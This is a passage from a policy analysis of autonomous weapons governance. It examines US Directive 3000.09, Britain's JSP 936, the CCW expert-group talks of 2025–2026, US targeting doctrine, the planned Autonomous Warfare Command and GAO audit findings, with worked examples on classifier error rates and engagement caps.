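The most important number is the rate of mistaken attacks. Suppose the classifier mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for the radar vehicle, and 200 trucks pass through the area in half an hour with no real radar among them. If the errors are independent, the chance that the weapon attacks a truck is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A ten-minute limit would expose about 67 trucks and reduce the chance to 6.5%. Keeping the 30 minutes but using a classifier that errs once in 100,000 would reduce it to 0.2%. Limits on time and area reduce the number of opportunities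 for a mistake, but only a performance bound limits the risk at each one. The directive requires the weapon to stay within limits on time and area, but sets the performance bound only at "acceptable levels".

Other questions divide in a similar way:

| Question | Settled by the directive | Left to the programme or its reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Must the munition cope with decoys? | Yes, tests must include an enemy who adapts | Which decoys to use and how many may fool it |
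| Does it need a working radio link to attack? | No general rule, as long as it keeps to the commander's limits | Whether to require one for this weapon |
| Can an update add a second type of vehicle? | Yes, after new tests | Whether the change is substantial enough for a new senior review |
| Must its operators have training? | Yes, and the service must certify them | The length of the course and the pass mark |
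| How many munitions may one operator supervise? | No figure | The number, and the evidence for it |

The last row is easy to underestimate. If each munition finds something worth checking every ten minutes, an operator with 20 of them gets a new case every 30 seconds.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that systems be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Pentagon officials often describe the policy in stricter terms. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not contain that phrase, and its definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that need no human involvement after activation. The official's statement is defensible if it meant that a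 person always activates the weapon, but it then gives little information about any particular attack.

Defenders argue that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon. Requiring a person to approve each shot would rule out Auto-Special just when a ship faces more missiles than its crew can handle. It might add little safety to a munition searching empty desert, where the commander has already made the main judgement by choosing the place and time. Schraagen's argument that humans can exercise control by setting boundaries before launch supports this view. Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology, and he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

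Critics answer that nobody can fail a test of "appropriate". The loitering munition could require an operator to approve every attack, give the operator ten seconds to veto it, or attack with nobody watching after launch. A programme could call any of these designs appropriate, and the directive provides no measurement by which a reviewer could prove it wrong. The phrase could also stay the same while practice changes greatly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the joint targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

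Legislation may not settle the matter. The Senate's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would have barred the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS noted that the draft did not explain what that judgment would look like. Writing the phrase into law would make it harder to remove without making it easier to measure. Horowitz is relaxed about revising the directive, but he wants Congress to establish in law that people have the central role in decisions to use force.

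The critics are right about the text. As the defenders say, one number could not cover both a ship's guns and a loitering munition, but each weapon should therefore have its own, and reviewers could already insist on that. Before fielding, they must verify that the system, its training and its doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement. For the version with a ten-second veto, they could require operators to stop at least 95 of 100 staged attacks on the wrong vehicle while supervising as many munitions as they would in combat. If an operator stopped only 60, the test would show that the design did not allow appropriate judgement in practice. The directive permits such a test but doesn't require it, and officials don't have to publish what they accepted instead.

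### The British rules in JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own rules, JSP 936 (*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*), in November 2024. They cover all military AI, including office software, and put into practice five ethical principles from 2022.

The principle on reliability is closer to an operating envelope than anything in the American text. It requires an AI system to meet its design and deployment criteria and perform within acceptable parameters. The ministry must keep reviewing and testing those parameters, particularly when the system learns or enters a new setting. The British principles are also more explicit that an operator may need to know the right environment for the system, when nobody should use it, and how it can fail, all of which the survey boat's operator would need to know.

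But under the British principle, the necessary knowledge varies with a person's role, while the American services must certify that a weapon's operators have had the training. Neither government sets a general numerical standard for performance. Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which is no more measurable than the American phrase.

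### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. An unpublished revision is possible, since the Pentagon did not publicly announce its new targeting doctrine in April.

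Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the president's memorandum as part of a more cautious approach than the administration first took. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* emphasises that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Both readings have support in the text, which calls for rigorous testing and also for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Those rewriting the directive have to decide whether a senior review is a safeguard or an unnecessary barrier.

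A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that an enemy might provoke an accident on an ally's territory so that the ally would close its bases to US forces. Such an enemy is a stronger version of the "adaptive adversary" because it wants the weapon to fire at the wrong target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a narrower revision to update the definitions.

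The memorandum's definition of robustness could cause trouble if the Pentagon copies it. The White House defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which fits an operating envelope well. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Engineers should want a weapon to degrade gently when it leaves its envelope, but a commander could take a "robust" label as permission to use the weapon outside it.

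It is also uncertain how far programmes follow the existing rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and officials from four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The survey cannot show that any weapon breached the directive, because some projects were at an early stage and the ten included surveillance and decision-making tools, to which the directive may not apply. More worryingly, the division that helps teach programmes about those principles had authority to hire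 ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

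## Limits on autonomous weapons proposed in international talks

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to stay within limits on time and area, but lets each commander choose them. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing whether international rules should limit the use of such weapons directly, by type of target, duration, area, number of engagements and presence of civilians. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule.

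### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning behind such limits in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published the study, which it conducted with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Something in the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The law of armed conflict still requires that person to limit the effects of an attack, and Boulanin, Davison and colleagues argue that this takes "reasonable certainty" about what those effects will be.

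The study recommends combining three kinds of control. The right-hand column applies them to the invented loitering munition that hunts radar vehicles.

| Kind of control | Measures in the study | For the loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| On the weapon's use | Type of target, task, duration, area, effects, and ways to deactivate it | One model of vehicle, 30 minutes, 4 km by 5 km |
| On the environment | Use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep them out during the operation | Soldiers close the roads first |
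| Through human supervision | Let the user watch the weapon and intervene | An operator can call off an attack by radio |

Combining the controls matters because an enemy can defeat one without affecting the others. For example, jamming cuts off the operator, but the 30-minute limit still applies.

Controlling the environment can also make up for a poor classifier. In the earlier example, a munition that mistook one truck in 1,000 for a radar had an 18% chance of attacking one of the 200 trucks that passed. If soldiers can keep every truck out, that chance is zero however bad the classifier is.

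### The Red Cross position

In a formal position adopted in May 2021, the ICRC called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on those used against people. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended limiting the targets, duration, area and scale of their use, allowing them only where civilians are absent, and requiring effective human supervision.

The ICRC's current proposals keep that structure and add draft treaty language. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It finds realistic combat hard to imagine in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces and criminals.

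The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are always military objects. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A weapon that recognises buses perfectly would still attack the afternoon passengers, because the bus looks the same.

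The restriction would prevent an autonomous weapon from attacking a bridge on a supply route or a house that the enemy uses as a headquarters, so a person would have to select those targets. This military disadvantage seems reasonable to accept, since a person with recent intelligence can determine things that a seeker cannot, such as whether a house is still a headquarters.

### The damage done before a human intervenes

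Limits on use can reduce harm even if nobody knows how reliable the weapon is. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, explains why using "damage potential", the damage a failing system could do before a human corrects it. Damage potential depends on how hazardous the task is, including where the system performs it, and on how long the failure lasts before a human corrects it. In the worst case, Scharre warns, an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

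Suppose a faulty weapon fires at a wrong target every 20 seconds, starting at time zero, and an operator stops it after 90 seconds. It fires at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds, five times in all. If the weapon may make only two engagements per authorisation, it stops by itself after the second. In general, a weapon that fires every s seconds and runs for t seconds before someone stops it makes

N = min( k, 1 + ⌊t/s⌋ )

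engagements, where k is the cap and ⌊t/s⌋ is t/s rounded down. An uncapped weapon can still fire no more rounds than it carries, here 12.

| When the operator stops it | Engagements without a cap | With a cap of two |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| After 90 seconds | 5 | 2 |
| Never, because the enemy has jammed the link | 12 | 2 |

The formula does not include the chance that the fault occurs, so the cap cuts the expected number of wrong engagements in the 90-second case by 60% whether that chance is one in ten or one in a million. Ninety seconds may be optimistic. After someone told the *Gettysburg*'s strike group to stop shooting at its own jets, the officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. At one shot every 20 seconds, the faulty weapon would fire 15 times in that period if it had the ammunition.

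Scharre used the argument to favour weapons that wait for a person to approve each engagement. A cap applies the same logic less strictly, and it has weaknesses that human approval does not. It cannot prevent the first mistake. Each Patriot fratricide in 2003 was a single engagement, so even a cap of one would not have saved either aircraft. A cap also gives no protection if the operator renews the authorisation without checking what the weapon has just hit, which automation complacency makes likely after a few uneventful weeks. Scharre also points out that every weapon of the same type may share a fault. A hundred faulty munitions with a cap of two each could make 200 wrong attacks, so a commander needs a cap for the whole group as well.

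Of the five proposed limits, those on number, time and area are the ones to rely on when reliability is unknown. A weapon can count its shots, time its search and check its position without identifying anything, and the F-16's ground-collision monitor already checks position this way. Limits on target type and civilian presence depend on the classifier or on intelligence available to the commander.

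### From the December draft to the September report

The CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible international instrument. Its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers four of the five limits explicitly:

| Proposed limit | Treatment in the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
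| Type of target | States should limit the types of target and restrict use to "military objects" |
| Duration | States should limit it |
| Area | States should limit it and define a perimeter |
| Number of engagements | States should limit how many the weapon can undertake autonomously |
| Presence of civilians | No direct limit, but the perimeter and the restriction on targets are meant to reduce harm to civilians |

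The draft gives no figures for its limits, which it offers as examples of how states "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It does, however, prohibit outright any weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. A cap on the number of attacks helps a commander limit effects but does little to help anticipate them, because even two mistaken attacks could land anywhere in the permitted area.

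Two other measures in the draft protect these limits. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, because a limit is ineffective if the weapon's software can raise it. States should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build it to disable itself.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further versions of the December draft from June, July and September 2026. The ICRC complained that by July the draft had dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature.

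The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes in the last week of bargaining, and the final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It kept a definition of the weapons, the need for human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

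It is less clear whether the limits on duration, area and number survived. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, did not mention them when he presented the report a week later, and Human Rights Watch does not list them among either the gains or the cuts. They may well survive in some form. The group had already concluded in 2023 that states should limit target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The chair told delegates on 3 September that part of the new text on human control closely followed that 2023 report, as recorded in the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

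If the proposed limits survive the talks, states will have agreed on some of the conditions in an operating envelope but dropped the language closest to a performance bound. Removing the word "design" may also weaken those conditions, because a commander cannot limit the number of engagements a munition carries out if its engineers gave it no way to count them.

Delegates also argued over whether "human" should describe control as well as judgment. The December draft used the phrase "human judgement and control", which became "control and human judgment" in the final session. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to attach "human" to both nouns. The order matters because software can control a weapon, and the Pentagon's safety precepts allow a "control entity" to be software. According to a United Nations transcript,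 Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is firmer. Before the adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record that it depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to another United Nations transcript. A weapon that chooses among a class of targets meets the definition, while one that attacks a particular formation its users selected may not. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction with its term "specific target group", so the loitering munition would count as autonomous under both definitions.

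### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's parties met from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November.

States agreed that the expert group would develop an instrument within two years and recommend what legal status it should have. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, said states would write the text first and then decide whether to make it binding, non-binding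 or a mixture (Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*).

Leaving the legal status until last lets states that oppose a treaty help draft the limits, but it also gives them a reason to keep the wording loose in case the text becomes binding. Türkiye, for example, joined the consensus in September only after recording that even the word "must" created no new obligations for it.

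### States that want binding limits and states that don't

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations, but these did not take place.

Human Rights Watch found in September that 76 states wanted to start negotiating a binding instrument. Of these, 70 were CCW parties, or 55% of the parties, which would be enough in a body that decided by majority vote. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating "an instrument", without committing them to a binding one.

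Austria argued for common rules at the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said that "a myriad of national approaches" would undermine international law, and that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, so its position makes it harder to dismiss binding limits as an idea for countries that do not expect to fight.

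Russia told the same preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that humans must control autonomous weapons, but wants each state to decide how. It also maintains that these weapons can reduce the harm of war and that existing international law applies to them in full. That law already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. But it does not specify how long a munition may search or how many times it may fire, so the proposed limits would add to it.

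Britain and China took less definite positions before the conference. Both wanted a new mandate that all parties could accept, and Britain stressed the need for military and technical expertise. The consensus rule favours states content with the present law, because that law stays in place if talks fail. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials therefore want states to prepare for negotiations outside the CCW. Those talks could produce stricter rules more quickly, but probably without the countries that build many of the weapons.

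### Would fixed limits work in fast combat?

A commander under heavy attack may have no time to renew an authorisation. Türkiye raised a related concern in September, stating for the record that references to control should not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

Suppose twelve missiles approach a warship within one minute, and its automatic defences can engage one every five seconds. Without a cap on engagements, the defences can engage all twelve. If the cap is two and each renewal takes ten seconds, they fire only eight times, at 0, 5, 15, 20, 30, 35, 45 and 50 seconds, so four missiles get through even if every shot hits.

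This is a decisive argument against a single low cap for every weapon, but the December draft lets states set the values to suit the context. The captain could set a cap of twelve, limit the targets to incoming missiles and confine the engagements to a sector with no friendly aircraft. Soldiers already work within similar limits when they mark out areas and times for artillery fire.

A cap on engagements is harder to set when the sky is crowded. With a cap of twelve, a faulty system can attack twelve friendly aircraft, but lowering the cap to two lets missiles through. Which risk is greater depends on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles the commander expects. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so a low cap would rarely have prevented a needed engagement. In a mass raid, a low cap could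 let through enough missiles to sink the ship being defended.

Flexible values have the same problem as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because a state could set a cap of 500 and call it suited to the context. A treaty could avoid this without fixing the number by requiring a commander to set every value before activation and record the reason, and by allowing only a human to raise a value. That would not stop a reckless commander, but there would be a record of who chose 500 and why.

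### Can anyone check?

A cap on engagements is harder for inspectors to verify than the number of missiles in a depot, because the cap is a value in software. A munition limited to two attacks looks identical to one limited to 20, and its owner can change the limit with an update the day after an inspection. States are unlikely to show the code to foreigners. The December draft makes even the exchange of legal review practices voluntary, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the final report should require it to share source code or training data.

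Some breaches would leave evidence. Investigators can map wreckage and date an explosion, so they could show that a munition struck 6 km outside its permitted area or an hour after its time limit. But they would need to know the limits, and no force will announce its search areas to the enemy. A state could partly solve this by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of each mission order before launch. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the order, but if the state later produces the document, investigators can confirm that nobody has altered it. The state could still refuse to produce it, or deposit the fingerprint of an order that the weapon never received.

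The objection is weaker than it seems, because much of the law of war works without inspections. The CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons, for example, has no inspection system. Armed forces also have their own reasons to obey some of these limits. Scharre's "mass fratricide", in which many weapons attack their own side, threatens the force that launches them, so a sensible force would cap engagements near its own troops even if its enemy did not. That incentive is much weaker over enemy territory, where most of the people at risk are the other side's civilians.

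## US targeting doctrine and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Commanders can confine a weapon to one area for half an hour without a treaty. US forces already use control measures that restrict where and when crews may fire and what they may fire at, and these measures can set much of an operating envelope. Some of them, called fire-support coordination measures, divide up the ground so that artillery and aircraft can attack quickly without hitting their own side.

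| Measure | Meaning for a crew | What it could limit for an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon control status | "Free": fire at anything not identified as friendly. "Tight": fire only at what you have identified as hostile. "Hold": fire only in self-defence or on a formal order | How certain an identification must be |
| No-fire area | Do not fire into this area, with narrow exceptions | Places to avoid |
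| Restrictive fire area | Fire into this area only within stated restrictions, unless the headquarters that set it up agrees | Conditions for one place |
| Kill box | Attack ground targets in this area without further coordination | The search area |
| Restricted operations zone | Stay out of this airspace unless you are one of its listed users | Friendly aircraft near the weapon |

Weapon control status determines whether a battery may fire at unidentified tracks. Suppose 30 friendly and ten enemy aircraft approach a battery, which correctly identifies 80% of each group and leaves the rest unknown. The battery would fire at six friendly aircraft under "free" and let two enemy aircraft through under "tight". A "hold" status would not have prevented the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado in 2003, because the crew fired in self-defence, which "hold" allows.

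These measures mostly cover the conditions half of an envelope. A no-fire area protects a hospital however poor a munition's classifier is, but the crew can't learn from it how often the classifier is wrong or in what weather, so someone has to put that information into orders.

### From a test result to an order

The invented loitering munition that hunts radar vehicles can serve as an example. Testers have measured its classifier only in visibility of 3 km or more. The crew launches from too far away to see the search area, so it depends on a scout's report, and fog may thicken while the munition is in the air. If forecasters expect visibility to fall by at most r km per hour, the scout's report must give at least

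3 + r × (age of the report + flight time + search time)

in kilometres, with the times in hours. With r = 2, a report 15 minutes old, a ten-minute flight and a 30-minute search, that comes to 4.8 km, which the staff round up to 5. A commander who cuts the search to ten minutes could launch at 4.2 km.

| Step | Wording |
|---|---|
| Order | Launch only if a scout's report less than 15 minutes old gives visibility of at least 5 km in the search area. Search for no more than 30 minutes |
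| Crew drill | One soldier reads out the visibility and the time of the report. Another compares both with a printed card before inserting the firing key |
| Stop condition | Recall the munition if a scout reports less than 3 km. Without a radio link, the munition ends its own search after 30 minutes |
| Authority | Any crew member may stop a launch. Only the brigade commander may permit one below 5 km, and nobody may permit one below 3 km until testers have covered those conditions |

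The margin in the order is there in case jamming prevents the crew from recalling the munition. Even then, visibility should still be above 3 km when the search ends, unless the forecast was wrong.

The order makes it easier to stop than to extend, because a needless stop forgoes one attack, while a careless extension sends the munition into untested conditions. The drill is the weakest part because, after fifty clear days, a crew will read out the numbers without thinking. Instructors should therefore occasionally slip in a report that is too old or a visibility of 4 km.

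### Robert Work's seven principles

Robert Work, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, thought existing policy was too vague about the link between a commander's decision and what the weapon then does. In his 2021 paper for CNAS, he proposed seven principles for the department to adopt:

1. A human chain of command sets the objectives, rules of engagement and limitations for every use of an autonomous weapon.
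2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill.
3. People cannot transfer responsibility for that decision to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must have enough information about its expected performance, its doctrine, the target and the surroundings.
5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it alone within authorised limits, including limits on place and time.
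6. The weapon meets the standard of appropriate human judgement if its attack follows directly from a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is behaving unexpectedly, and someone must investigate every unintended attack on noncombatants.

The requirement to have enough information is the closest to a requirement for an operating envelope. A brigade commander who does not know about the 3 km limit does not have enough information.

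Work does not think a person must supervise every step. His example is a dispenser that releases 40 small guided warheads over a group of armoured vehicles. The warheads attack within seconds, so supervising each one would take 40 operators. This argument is convincing for a weapon that strikes almost at once in a small area, but less so for one that searches for a long time. Fifteen minutes after launch, a ship that can sail at 30 knots may be anywhere in a circle of 177 square nautical miles. After 30 minutes the circle covers 707. Doubling the delay quadruples the area in which a missile might find the wrong ship, and Work's principles do not specify when the original decision becomes too old.

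After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a munition that could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles (161 km²) for missile launchers, eight times the area given to the hypothetical munition. LOCAAS passed its tests, but officials never fielded it because they feared that the risk of a wrong attack grew with the area and duration of the search. A radio link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have added cost and created new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. Work cites the case as proof that the military will give up a weapon it cannot trust, but it is a single case and depended on the caution of the officials in charge at the time.

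### Advance control planning

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders do most of their thinking before a mission, when they have time. The model is the medical advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they should get if they can no longer decide. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" for periods when nobody can intervene because the system is too fast, too slow to hold anyone's attention, or out of contact.

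The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators. They would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow. At a tenth of normal speed, the loitering munition's 40-second attack would last almost seven minutes. At 60 times normal speed, a 72-hour undersea patrol would take 72 minutes.

The finished directive would describe the system, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also cover legal duties, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged vehicles, the records the system must keep, and who is responsible for each function. The officer who signs the directive needs to know the system well. More senior commanders need a summary of its main decision points, and they accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

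The munition's visibility limit would fit under terrain and weather. But none of the headings requires a measured error rate, so a team could complete them all and leave out the performance bound.

A harder problem is that plans usually fail once fighting begins. Devitt acknowledges this, citing the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. A directive can contain many more branches than a plan written for soldiers, but it can cover only situations that somebody imagined, and the system must detect when it is outside them. Devitt describes a sensor that is 95% confident it sees a truck when an enemy has set out cardboard cut-outs of wheels, and concedes that it can be very hard to know in advance when a system has become untrustworthy. A sensible directive would therefore end the mission in any unlisted situation, but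 a system that has been fooled will not detect that it is in one.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without telling the public. The revised text is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Public knowledge of the revision comes from Bloomberg News, which reviewed the document. NDTV republished Bloomberg's report that June.

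A new chapter on the future of targeting is the most controversial part. It describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates each action, and predicts a shift to AI that initiates actions while people monitor. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The same document also says forces must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting says automation is no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but, according to Bloomberg, does not supply them.

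A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This need not contradict the new chapter, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. It is harder to reconcile with the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot. The official may not count their older, rule-based software as AI, but that distinction does not change the risk to a pilot flying past a battery.

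The quoted passages express both openness and caution, but they set no operating limits. A commander warned against over-reliance still does not know how often a particular tool is wrong, or how many of its recommendations an officer can check properly in an hour. Service manuals may contain such figures. Joint doctrine is normally too general to include them, but it could at least tell commanders to ask for them.

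Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent mistakes. For example, software could compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd, such as a school next to a military base, for a person to review. The Pentagon had recently announced an investigation into a strike on such a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision reflected lessons from that war.

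### Interim approvals for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo changing how officials approve weapons against drones. According to a summary by the trade site ExecutiveGov, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, so that operators can use a system while others complete the paperwork. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

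Hegseth also barred the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a version of the guidance dated 5 November, officials are to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

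Much of this is reasonable. An interim approval with an end date and narrow conditions resembles the task-based certification that the department's own testers recommend. Hegseth also wrote that delivering a system counts as success only if operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. He left the rules on operational use unchanged.

ExecutiveGov describes a duty to explain a refusal but none to explain an approval, so a busy official has an incentive to approve. Officials can also apply another service's tests to conditions those tests didn't cover. A radio jammer that worked safely at a desert base might disrupt aircraft beside a civil airport. Because the threat and equipment are the same, an official who wanted to reject the earlier tests would have to argue that the new location was a "material change".

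### A command for autonomous warfare

Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The team creating it, called Project Agincourt, is led by Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the command should reach its initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. West's memo of 30 November set several earlier deadlines:

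| Date | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers over acquisition and other matters |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |

Vincent writes that the planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs authorisation in law. But according to the National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although its commander needs Senate confirmation and the special budget powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The second account is more convincing because it cites the statute and a precedent, the re-establishment of Space Command in 2019. A Senate committee has drafted its own version of the command, with dedicated career fields and authority over operational tests.

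Separate career fields could keep operators in their jobs for longer than the Army kept its Patriot crews. Devitt's planning would also need specialists who can sit through long simulations and reason about probabilities. But a recruit who started in January 2027 would have nine months' experience when the command opened, and Hawley considers several years necessary. The Army is expanding its own robotics careers, but it also wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 financial year, so the equipment may well arrive before there are experienced people to operate it.

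The National Law Review expects Project Agincourt's portfolio office to handle development and developmental testing, and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. This division creates a different risk, because a task force responsible for deploying a weapon has a reason to approve it. But people who test a weapon and also train its operators could pass on the kind of warning that never reached the Patriot crews. The arrangement would be safer if an outside tester could still withhold approval.

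The mission statement that Vincent quotes concerns building and sustaining cheap unmanned forces in large numbers. It does not mention operating limits.

### What the Government Accountability Office found

The GAO's October 2026 review, requested in a Senate committee report, is the best recent evidence on how well the Pentagon follows its own AI guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says the department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* says auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about ten selected uses.

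Most of the ten projects had at least begun to set up oversight and apply the department's six principles for responsible AI. Officials from six projects had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment, KJZZ reports. Teams that look for risks usually find some, so this is not necessarily a bad sign. The doubts about monitoring in three projects, described earlier, are more troubling, because without monitoring nobody would learn when a system left its tested conditions.

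The auditors did not choose the ten projects at random, so the results cannot be used to estimate a rate for all 378. Even in a random sample, three in ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where parts of the department discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of those parts told the GAO that closer collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period. Officials did not expect to fill the responsible-AI division's seven vacant posts during a reorganisation.

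The GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the six principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions, so a project that ignores them may not break any rule.

### Field first or set limits first?

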